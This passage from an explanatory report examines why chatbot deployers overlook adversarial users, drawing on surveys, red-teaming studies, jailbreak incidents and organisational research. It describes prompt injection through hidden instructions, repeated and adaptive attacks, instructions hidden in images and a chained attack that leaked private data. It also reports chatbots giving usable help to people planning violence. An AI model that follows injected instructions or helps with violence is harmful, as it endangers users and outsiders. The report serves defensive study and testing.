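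The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) covers many more organisations, with 804 respondents in 92 countries. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes them as senior executives, academics, people from civil society and cybersecurity leaders in the public sector. The share of respondents who said their organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37 per cent in the 2025 edition to 64 per cent in the 2026 edition.

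A change in who answered could explain some of this increase, but it is large enough that many organisations have probably started to check. In the World Economic Forum's *The trends reshaping cybersecurity*, a chapter of the same report, 40 per cent of organisations say they review their tools periodically and 24 per cent say they do so once. A single check before launch would not have caught a fault like the one DPD blamed on a system update. About a third of organisations have no process, although 94 per cent of respondents expected AI to be the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity in the coming year.

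Many of these assessments may not consider adversarial users. The question does not mention them, and "AI tools" could mean either a program that helps staff write emails or a public chatbot. A company could truthfully answer yes if it had only asked a supplier where it stores data and who can read it. That is a sensible check, but it doesn't test whether a customer can persuade the chatbot to grant a refund. The 64 per cent is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of organisations like these that consider adversarial users before deployment.

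### The deployers nobody asked

This research includes some people from small organisations. Everyone Bieringer and colleagues interviewed worked at a company with fewer than 200 employees, and 22 per cent of Grosse and colleagues' respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 50. But most of these participants worked directly with machine learning. Kumar and colleagues included only organisations with relatively mature investments in the technology, and left out start-ups. Mink and colleagues required participants to have at least a year's experience of developing predictive models or gathering data for them.

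Neither the manager at Larkfield nor a car dealer who had bought Fullpath's chatbot would have qualified for either study. Some small deployers may have answered the World Economic Forum's survey, but its published figures on AI assessments don't separate them from banks and ministries.

Refusals to take part may also have skewed the findings. Grosse and colleagues report that nine people looked at their questionnaire and declined to fill it in because they lacked the knowledge, had never encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. Their absence would make practitioners look better informed than they are. Two multinational companies refused to take part in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews after assessing the risk to themselves, so the interviews could have missed companies that know a great deal.

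A shop manager in 2026 does not necessarily know less about these attacks than the specialists of 2020 did. She has probably never heard of membership inference, but she may have tried to talk a chatbot out of a refusal. Anyone can try that, whereas the older attacks required knowledge that few people outside the field had. None of these studies asked people like her whether they had ever tricked a chatbot, or whether they had considered that their customers might.

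## Why does testing before launch miss adversarial users?

Most tests before launch measure how a chatbot usually behaves, while an adversarial user looks for a case where it fails. Even careful testing with ordinary conversations therefore gives a deployer almost no information about such users. Tests that include attacks do better, but they often reuse known attacks, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something new.

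### Average and worst case

Suppose Larkfield's manager asks staff and friends to hold 1,000 test conversations with the assistant, and all of them go well. The assistant may still fail occasionally. If it failed in 0.3 per cent of such conversations, the chance of 1,000 in a row without a failure would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5 per cent. The manager can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure.

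A limit of 0.3 per cent would still allow 60 failures a month at 20,000 conversations, the invented monthly figure used earlier for Larkfield. The limit also applies only if customers behave like the testers, who were trying to find out whether the assistant worked. If one real conversation in a thousand is adversarial, the assistant could fail in every adversarial conversation and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.1 per cent. At that rate of adversarial use, even a random sample of 1,000 customer conversations would include no adversarial ones more than a third of the time.

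The same arithmetic applies to developers' results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this good result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent for attacks of that kind.

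### Repeated attempts

Even an attack that works 2 per cent of the time can be a serious problem, because an attacker can usually try more than once. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. In 20 tries, the number Larkfield might face in a month, it is about 33 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before, but real attempts often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38 per cent within ten, fairly close to the reported figure, but 99 per cent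 within 100.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it tested an AI agent that could read emails and files. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes how CAISI hid instructions in that material to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. It would have reached almost exactly 100 per cent if each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success. The increase was probably smaller because the average combined easy and hard tasks, and repetition helps little when an attack nearly always works or almost never does.

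The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It gives every attempt the same odds, but a person can learn from each refusal and change the next message. Different users' attempts aren't independent either, because once someone posts a successful message, as happened at the Watsonville car dealership, the next user can copy it.

Copying matters because some messages are much more dangerous than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this with what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular message produces the unwanted output. They found that many messages that a model almost always refuses have a small chance of success. If n messages have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and a user sends each once, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

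> 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many messages gets harmful output from an AI system can be high even when the chance for each message is low. Users will mostly share the messages that worked, though, so the ones that circulate after a viral post are likely to be among those with the highest chance of working.

A small test probably won't include the messages that trick a model into harmful output. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of messages, while models in public use process billions a day. They therefore tried to use a small set of messages to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one. Their method takes the ten riskiest messages in the test, measures how steeply the risk rises among them, and extends that trend to the larger set. In one set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information,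 they used 900 messages to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

A developer could use such forecasts to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. But the simulated attackers in the study did not adapt to the model, and the small and large sets of messages came from the same source. The researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may change what they send. A forecast based on polite questions from Larkfield's staff would have the same flaw as the 1,000 clean conversations.

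### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Testers usually include attacks by using a benchmark, a fixed set of requests that they put to every system. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check* that most benchmarks for generative AI consist of separate questions, each with a single reply. They argue that such static tests can obscure security weaknesses that appear only in deployment or over a longer period. For example, a test of single questions would not have revealed Bing Chat's trouble with long conversations.

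A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. A developer can train its next model to resist those attacks, and the test score will improve whether or not the model resists other attacks any better.

CAISI tested how large this difference could be. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, that resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using only some of the tasks in the test. On the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they were not designed for. A developer that had tried only the known attacks could have reported real progress and would have had no sign of the larger weakness.

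Testing can also miss weaknesses in defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

These results come from expert attackers, and Nasr and colleagues assumed their attackers had plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. A parcel company's frustrated customer is a far less capable attacker, so the 90 per cent figure does not predict what an ordinary business will experience. CAISI's tests also concerned hidden instructions rather than users who argue with a chatbot.

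Ordinary users can, however, reuse attacks that experts have found. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. In later tests, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack that took an expert days to find on a leading model might therefore work immediately on the cheaper model a small shop uses.

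Careful testing can miss problems even when the testers adapt. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restricted its use for cyberattacks, among other things. In the weeks before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations worked together, spending thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly.

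SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The US government then told Anthropic about another possible jailbreak. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic called it "narrow, non-universal" and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic added that other models could do the same. Willison wrote that he lost access to Fable 5 that evening, and Anthropic later brought the model back.

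The seriousness of that weakness is disputed, and most of the available detail comes from Anthropic. But the case shows that testers and users can have different aims, because the testers had looked for a method that worked on almost everything, while someone who wants help with one task needs only a method that works for that task. Anthropic afterwards began developing a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

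### Why builders find it hard to imagine abuse

The people who test a small deployer's chatbot are often those who set it up. Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, argued in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that they are poorly placed to find its weaknesses, because engineers think about how to make things work, whereas security requires thinking about "how things can be made to fail".

Schneier's main example is a toy ant farm. Instead of ants, the box contained a card that the buyer could send to the company with an address. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

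He also describes a student on a computer security course who collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. Most customers would be pleased with the quick service, but the student wondered who else could collect a car that way. Like those customers, a manager who asks Larkfield's assistant about a late parcel and gets the right answer has no particular reason to ask what it would do for someone else.

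Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly consider failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security specialists consider failures that someone arranges. Larkfield's staff might test what happens when a customer mistypes an order number, which prepares them for accidents but not for a user who rewords a request after it fails. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier asks designers to imagine an intelligent, malicious adversary inside the system who keeps looking for new ways to subvert it.

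Memory may add to the problem. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, describes the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. A manager who has just watched hundreds of pleasant test conversations, but has never seen an attack, can easily picture another pleasant conversation and may think attacks are rarer than they are.

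The evidence for this explanation is thin. Schneier supports his claim about engineers with anecdotes, and he admits he has only speculated about how much of the security mindset is innate. The student experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues are more direct evidence. They suggest that the difficulty can be reduced, since students took more security measures when explicitly asked to, but the students were writing software rather than testing chatbots.

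Grosse and Ebert's survey also gives reason to doubt Schneier's view that this kind of thinking is unnatural for most people. Few of the many users who had tried to get past a refusal can have been security specialists. People evidently look for ways around someone else's rule when it keeps them from something they want. If so, Larkfield's manager could test the assistant better by giving her colleagues a goal, such as getting it to offer a free spade or write a rude poem about the shop, than by asking them whether it works.

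### What Microsoft found by testing whole systems

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products before and after release. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. Some were models, and others were applications that connected a model to tools, databases and other software.

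One of the main lessons Microsoft's testers drew is that testing the model alone is not enough. An attack that works on a model may fail against the finished product because a filter might stop it. A product can also have weaknesses that its model lacks. In one operation, the testers examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. They found that an outdated piece of ordinary video software would let an attacker use a specially made file to reach parts of the company's internal network. Questioning the model would not have revealed this flaw, and better safety training would not have fixed it. The product team updated the software and isolated it from the network.

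In another operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They got an application to reveal which internal functions it could use, then used hidden instructions to make it write a program that ran those functions, which gave them private user data. Each step depended on the application's connections as well as on what the model would write. Anyone who tested only the model's replies would also have missed the product links that appeared beneath a refusal by Amazon's shopping assistant.

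Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as, and sometimes better than, methods that use a model's internal calculations to search for the most effective input. Those methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. The testers wrote the inputs by hand for the attack on private data. In another case, a model that could read pictures usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the instructions were in an image.

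They cite similar evidence from outside Microsoft. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a system for detecting fraudulent sites, and found that the attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. A deployer that expects attackers to use mathematical methods may therefore be unprepared for those who use simple tricks.

Microsoft's team has unusually broad experience, but its paper is the company's own account, illustrated with five case studies. The paper doesn't report how many weaknesses the testers found, or how many of those they would have missed by testing only the models.

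Test results from one setting could badly mislead a deployer whose product works in another. VentureBeat reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

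The rest of the system can also make a model safer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own chat service, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, than when accessed directly without a system prompt.

### What testing can still establish

No deployer can test every possible message, so it would be unfair to blame one for failing to do so. If a model recognises 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token messages, and customers can write much longer ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. They conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. A deployer that misses one strange sentence may still have tested well, unlike one that never tried to trick the system.

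A single successful attack in testing shows that a weakness exists, and the deployer can then repair it and test again. Microsoft did this in several rounds with its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that such work makes attacks harder, ideally until the gain isn't worth the effort. That may stop a bored customer, who will probably give up after a few minutes, but it is less reassuring when someone wants help with a serious crime.

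Tests can also compare products under the same conditions. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 20 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure predicts what will happen in a particular shop, but such a large difference is useful to someone choosing a model. A deployer can also repeat its own tests after each update.

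Testing conversations with ordinary users is still worthwhile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an adversarial user works to get it. The 1,000 clean conversations are reasonable evidence about the risk of accidental harmful output, provided the testers resemble the shop's customers.

Larkfield can get stronger evidence about adversarial users by testing the parts of the system that don't depend on the model's judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise deployers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. A tester can therefore take the model's place and send requests straight to the shop's order tool, including requests for other customers' orders. If the tool refuses those, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone has found the words to trick the assistant. This test can't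 prevent the assistant from writing a rude poem, but it can show whether a customer who fools the model completely would get anyone else's address.

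## What in an organisation keeps adversarial users out of its plans?

An organisation can launch a chatbot that isn't ready for adversarial users even when some of its staff know about them. In interviews, such staff describe warnings that came too late to change a product, and managers whose careers depended on launching it. When several companies contribute to one chatbot, each can assume another has dealt with the problem. The evidence is strongest for launch pressure, but most of it comes from staff who worked on issues like fairness and privacy rather than jailbreaks.

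### Testers who arrive late

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who attack generative AI systems as part of their work (red teaming) or work closely with those who do. Some worked for technology companies, some for firms that test other companies' systems, and others at universities. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. The researchers found that organisations weakened this work through what the paper calls resistance, mediocrity and inertia.

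Resistance is an organisation's refusal to make a necessary change after testers find a serious weakness. Late testing makes this more likely. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before release. Fixing a serious weakness at that stage is expensive and may delay the launch.

One participant had tested weather-prediction software. He and his colleagues made it produce false reports of disasters, and the organisation's leaders at first thought these might help promote the product on social media. Then the testers got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. This exposed a basic design flaw that the defenders could not fix, and the leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the staff who defend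 the system. Another participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to save trouble later.

Testers often had little authority to resist such pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in a product's design has to persuade more senior people who have already spent months on it.

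Ren and colleagues use "mediocrity" to describe organisations that are willing to deal with harmful output but address only the worst of it, often to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shop said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". She said regulators were unlikely to single it out, so it put shareholders first.

Fixed keyword lists suit this attitude. One participant worked for a social media company whose AI system commented on users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored part of a keyword list and discussed nothing outside the list. Another participant, who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

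A list of forbidden words gives testers a clear point to stop and a manager a result to report. But it covers only the words somebody thought to include. A chatbot can agree to sell a car for one dollar, or call its owner's service useless, without using any of them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a wider concern that companies sometimes red team for show, partly because the field has no agreed scope or criteria.

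Inertia occurs when a red team finds few problems because of the organisation's habits rather than because the system is safe. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for flaws in that training, and so search where the defenders expect them to. Another participant's manager told testers to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed those. This was risky because customers can copy old attacks, and some models are still vulnerable to them.

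Few of the participants used research on real users to decide what to test. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. The one exception was a testing firm that recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers, so at least one organisation saw value in involving adversarial users before launch.

The study is small and covers one country. Government agencies helped to compile the longer keyword list, so tests of this kind may be more common in China than elsewhere. All the participants came from organisations that already did some red teaming or research on it. Their accounts show how an organisation can weaken its preparations for adversarial users, but one that has never thought of attacking its own chatbot may overlook such users for quite different reasons.

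### Launch dates and performance targets

Responsible AI staff, who work to prevent AI products from doing harm through bias, loss of privacy and similar faults, described much the same pressures before most companies had a chatbot. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees.

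Most of these staff met with goodwill. One said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams might reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hardest to make. Several participants said that giving advice at the design stage had gone much better.

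Companies also guided their teams by "North Star" metrics, a few figures such as revenue or monthly users that everyone worked to raise. One participant had interned at a company that depended on users spending time on its platform. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its AI products as they were than by adding some friction to make them safer. He saw no one produce such evidence while he was there.

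Someone who warns about jailbreaks has the same difficulty. A manager can calculate the cost of a month's delay, whereas the attack may never happen. If the company takes precautions and they work, there is no incident to point to, and the precautions can look like a waste of money.

A successful attack can even improve some metrics. Suppose Larkfield judges its assistant by the share of conversations it completes without passing the customer to staff. A customer who talks the assistant into a refund he isn't owed leaves satisfied without an employee's help, so the conversation counts as a success. A company that measured how long people chatted would likewise have been pleased with the two-hour conversations in which Bing Chat went wrong.

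A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues "rarely surface". Academics had criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. He also mentioned launch reviews and metrics, and may have taken a product's success by those measures as a sign that nothing was wrong.

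Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. The intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations can also weaken a chatbot's defences. If the person who added an odd-looking rule to a system prompt has moved to another team, the next person to tidy up the prompt may delete the rule without knowing which attack it was meant to prevent.

Ali and colleagues did their research around the time ChatGPT was released, but newer work suggests that the incentives have not changed much. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports on a survey and on interviews with product managers who work with generative AI. The managers' rewards depended on delivering products, while responsibility for ethics often came with no clear task. One manager couldn't get the promotion they wanted without launching something, because "promotions and rewards are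 very tied to shipping stuff".

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Leaders often opposed staff requests for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even greater difficulty because they were struggling to survive and had no team dedicated to responsible AI.

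Deng and colleagues also found improvement. In the earlier studies, fairness testing often depended on one determined employee or began only after a public scandal. Since 2023, more companies have created specialist jobs, written internal policies and made some tests routine. People who raise concerns are therefore in a stronger position, even if they still have to contend with launch deadlines.

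It is less certain how far these findings apply to adversarial users. Most of the studies are about fairness, explainability and privacy, and those that mention low priority did not necessarily measure it. Companies may take a warning about attackers more seriously than one about ethics, since they already accept that security costs money. But the risk that a customer might coax a rude poem out of a chatbot can seem too trivial to delay a launch for, and a manager under pressure has an incentive to see it that way.

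Pressure to deploy can also come from people's own enthusiasm. The testers at Deutsche Telekom wrote in 2023 that companies should first ask whether a language model makes sense for the task, and that they often skip this question "in the euphoria". They also advised developers to involve security experts early. As security specialists, they had an interest in giving that advice, but it matches what the staff in Ali and colleagues' study said about being consulted too late. Larkfield's manager has no investors to impress, but she may still want the assistant running before the spring rush. If she is excited about it, she is unlikely to spend the last week trying to make it produce harmful output.

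### A chatbot with several suppliers

A small company usually has no red team or ethics staff. It may instead expect its suppliers to have dealt with adversarial users, as some of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 did.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 programmers who build software on models that other organisations have trained, and surveyed another 86. Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to prevent failures. One said that many people choose models from Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

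When the survey asked these programmers about malicious use of their software, 87 per cent rated it a very or extremely important risk to address. But only 5 of the 16 interviewees had brought it up, while 13 mentioned harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Survey respondents also tested for misuse less often than they tested the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answers were biased or unreliable. About 27 per cent gave misuse tests a low priority, compared with 16 per cent for tests of the model's behaviour.

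Gao and colleagues compared these concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database and classed 28 per cent of the cases as involving malicious use. The figure is not a rate for chatbots, because malicious use covers more than jailbreaks and the database favours failures that reach the news. It still suggests that the programmers paid too little attention to something they readily agreed was important. A shop that buys a finished chatbot knows less than the programmers do about how it works and has more reason to trust the supplier.

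Model developers and the companies that deploy their models may have quite different expectations about who should test for safety. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes safety tests for finished applications and stresses that these should add to the developers' own tests, not replace them. It also acknowledges that such tests could shift the burden from developers to the companies that use their models. On this view, a deployer has to test its own product even if the developer has tested the model thoroughly. The programmer who thought Meta's name was reassurance enough did not share this view.

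Conventional cloud providers often publish a list of what they protect and what the customer must protect. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with AI systems, whose builders often leave security to the model, through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. Microsoft has published such a list for AI. But a list like this, or a clause in a developer's terms that makes the deployer answerable for its users, helps only if someone at the deployer reads it and acts on it. A manager could accept the terms without reading them and not learn about her duties until after the first incident.

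The more companies are involved, the harder it is for any of them to see the whole product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third adds guardrails and information about the business. None of them necessarily knows how the others' parts behave. A similar chain of companies was behind the chatbot at the Watsonville car dealership.

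Suppose Larkfield had bought its assistant from a vendor, which had built it on a large developer's model. The vendor includes a feature that refunds damaged goods up to £40, and the manager switches it on. A customer whose plants arrived healthy tells the assistant they were dead, adds a sad story about his mother's birthday and gets a refund. He then describes his method on a gardening forum.

The developer has probably thought about adversarial users more than anyone else in the chain. But its testers were checking whether the model would help with weapons or malware. They have never heard of Larkfield, so they can't know which refunds the shop would want to refuse, and the customer's message contains nothing that a developer would train a model to reject. If another company hosts the model, its staff will mainly care about keeping the service running and keeping intruders out, so they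 will treat the refund as ordinary traffic.

The vendor is better placed than the shop to anticipate adversarial users. It should know that people can manipulate a model, and it can see what happens at every shop that uses its product, so an attack on one shop could lead it to protect the rest. However, the product is supposed to save work, and a refund feature that asks for proof saves less. The shop, rather than the vendor, bears the loss from undeserved refunds, and the vendor's staff may also assume that a shop that switches on refunds has decided it can afford a few of them.

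The manager knows more about dishonest customers than any of these companies. She has dealt for years with people who claim that healthy plants were dead, and her staff always ask for a photograph. She doesn't tell the vendor this because it seems too obvious to mention, and she assumes that an assistant intelligent enough to handle refunds will check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that deployers in general are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

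The manager at Larkfield knows that customers lie about dead plants, and the vendor knows that customers can persuade a model to break its rules, but nobody connects these facts when the manager switches on the refunds. All the companies could truthfully tell an investigator that they had done their usual work.

Buying from a vendor can also make a small deployer safer. If Larkfield had set up the assistant itself, the manager would have needed to know about jailbreaks as well as dead plants. A careful vendor that had already lost money at another shop might have insisted on the photograph.

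### Between security and content

In a larger organisation, each department can also assume that another is responsible. A security team normally protects systems and data, so when something goes wrong it checks whether anyone broke in or took anything. If a customer has only made the chatbot write an insulting poem, the team may leave the matter to the people who handle public relations or content moderation. Those people are used to judging text, and if they hear that a user has "hacked" the chatbot, they may leave it to security. Both decisions would be reasonable, but neither team would plan for the next user who tries the same thing.

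Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between safety and security. Qi and colleagues, cited by Gao and colleagues, argue for separating safety (preventing a system from harming its surroundings) from security (protecting the system against malicious outsiders). A jailbreak falls under both, because a malicious outsider gets the system to harm its surroundings. Other researchers prefer a broader definition of safety that includes deliberate attacks.

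The evidence that companies divide the work this way is indirect. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers saw their work differently. A tester at an outsourcing firm described his as imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, while an expert in risk management compared his to that of internet content moderators. The tester might miss a poem, and the risk expert a route into the order database. But the two men worked for different organisations, so their answers don't show that two departments in the same company had each left a jailbreak to the other.

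Ali and colleagues came closer to such a case. They reported that some product teams treated ethical concerns as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff. But the split was between product and ethics staff, and the harm in question was usually bias.

Some findings suggest the opposite. Several of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked systems and suggested how to defend them, so their organisations had combined the roles. Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which staff worked with customer service and with trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse by users, to bring incidents reported by users into formal audits. At a company that does this, a complaint about a swearing chatbot can reach someone who can change the system.

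Many companies may lack a clear way to report jailbreaks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red teaming with the older practice in computer security, and finds that AI red teams and the organisations they test have not yet shown the same commitment to working together. It cites critics who complain of distrust between the two and unclear procedures for reporting what testers find. If professional testers don't know where to report a jailbreak, DPD's customer-service staff probably wouldn't have known either.

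## Do deployers fail to foresee misuse, or foresee it and accept it?

Some deployers overlook adversarial users, but others expect them and launch anyway. A deployer that releases a chatbot unprepared for misuse may never have thought of it (oversight). It may have thought of it and judged that it would cost less to tolerate than to prevent (acceptance). Or it may have believed that nobody could know how people would misuse the product until they had it (learning by release). A warning helps a deployer that hasn't thought of the misuse, but makes little difference to one that has already decided to accept it.

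For organisations that are new to AI, like the car dealership in Watsonville, the most natural explanation is that they did not foresee misuse. Even Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing Chat for entertainment. But foresight comes in degrees, and a deployer can agree that misuse is a serious risk, as most of the programmers in Gao and colleagues' survey did, without giving it much attention.

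### Who pays when a chatbot fails

Accepting some misuse can make business sense. Shops put up with some shoplifting because a guard at every shelf would cost more than the stolen goods. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Larkfield's assistant saves £24,000 a year in staff time. The manager expects that about once a year someone will trick it into writing a rude poem, which will cost the shop £2,000 in lost orders and time spent apologising. A consultant offers to test the assistant for £5,000 a year, which would halve the number of poems. The shop would be spending £5,000 to save £1,000, so she declines. She has foreseen the misuse, and accepting it is the right decision for the shop.

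The known incidents suggest that the costs are often this low. DPD switched off the AI part of its chat and its delivery business continued, while Fullpath used its incident in advertising. Neither is known to have lost much business, though a company that had would have little reason to announce it.

The calculation changes when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose the assistant can look up any customer's order, and fraudsters trick it into revealing phone numbers, which they use to cheat Larkfield's customers out of £8,000 a year. A check in the order tool would prevent this for £3,000 a year. But few victims would learn where the fraudsters got their number, so the shop expects to pay only £500 of the £8,000. The check would save the shop and its customers £5,000 a year overall, but the shop itself would expect to be £2,500 worse off.

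In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI acknowledged that what is good for a user may not be good for society. It used the term "negative externality", which economists use for harm that falls on outsiders. Its example was automated copywriting, which can help the people who publish the text but make information worse for everyone else. OpenAI added that it would invest in safety even if this reduced commercial usefulness.

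Outsiders can suffer much worse harm than bad copywriting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI had already deactivated the attacker's ChatGPT account over discussions of gun violence. Alarmed employees urged the company to tell the police, but it decided not to. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the violations did not meet its threshold for a referral, "credible and imminent planning". The attacker then opened a second account.

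OpenAI had noticed this user, so its decision was not an oversight. A high threshold also protects people who write about violence but never plan any, so the decision doesn't show that the company weighed lives against money. OpenAI may now bear some of the consequences. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new suits concern the company's alleged role in the shooting.

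### Ten chatbots and plain requests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, argues that companies whose chatbots help violent people have made a business choice. In March 2026, it published a study of ten chatbots with the broadcaster CNN. Researchers had posed as teenage boys in November and December 2025, using 18 scenarios that included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that each conversation had four messages, two suggesting that the user had violence in mind and two asking for practical help, such as a location or a weapon. The researchers ran every combination twice and collected 72 responses from each chatbot, 720 in total.

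Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots tested gave usable help in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases.

The testers pretended to be someone else but otherwise used hardly any trickery. They gave the chatbot reason to be suspicious, then asked in plain language. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbots resist jailbreaks, but it is relevant to whether companies foresee misuse. A company almost certainly expected that an angry teenager would ask about weapons, even if it might not have thought of an ingenious trick.

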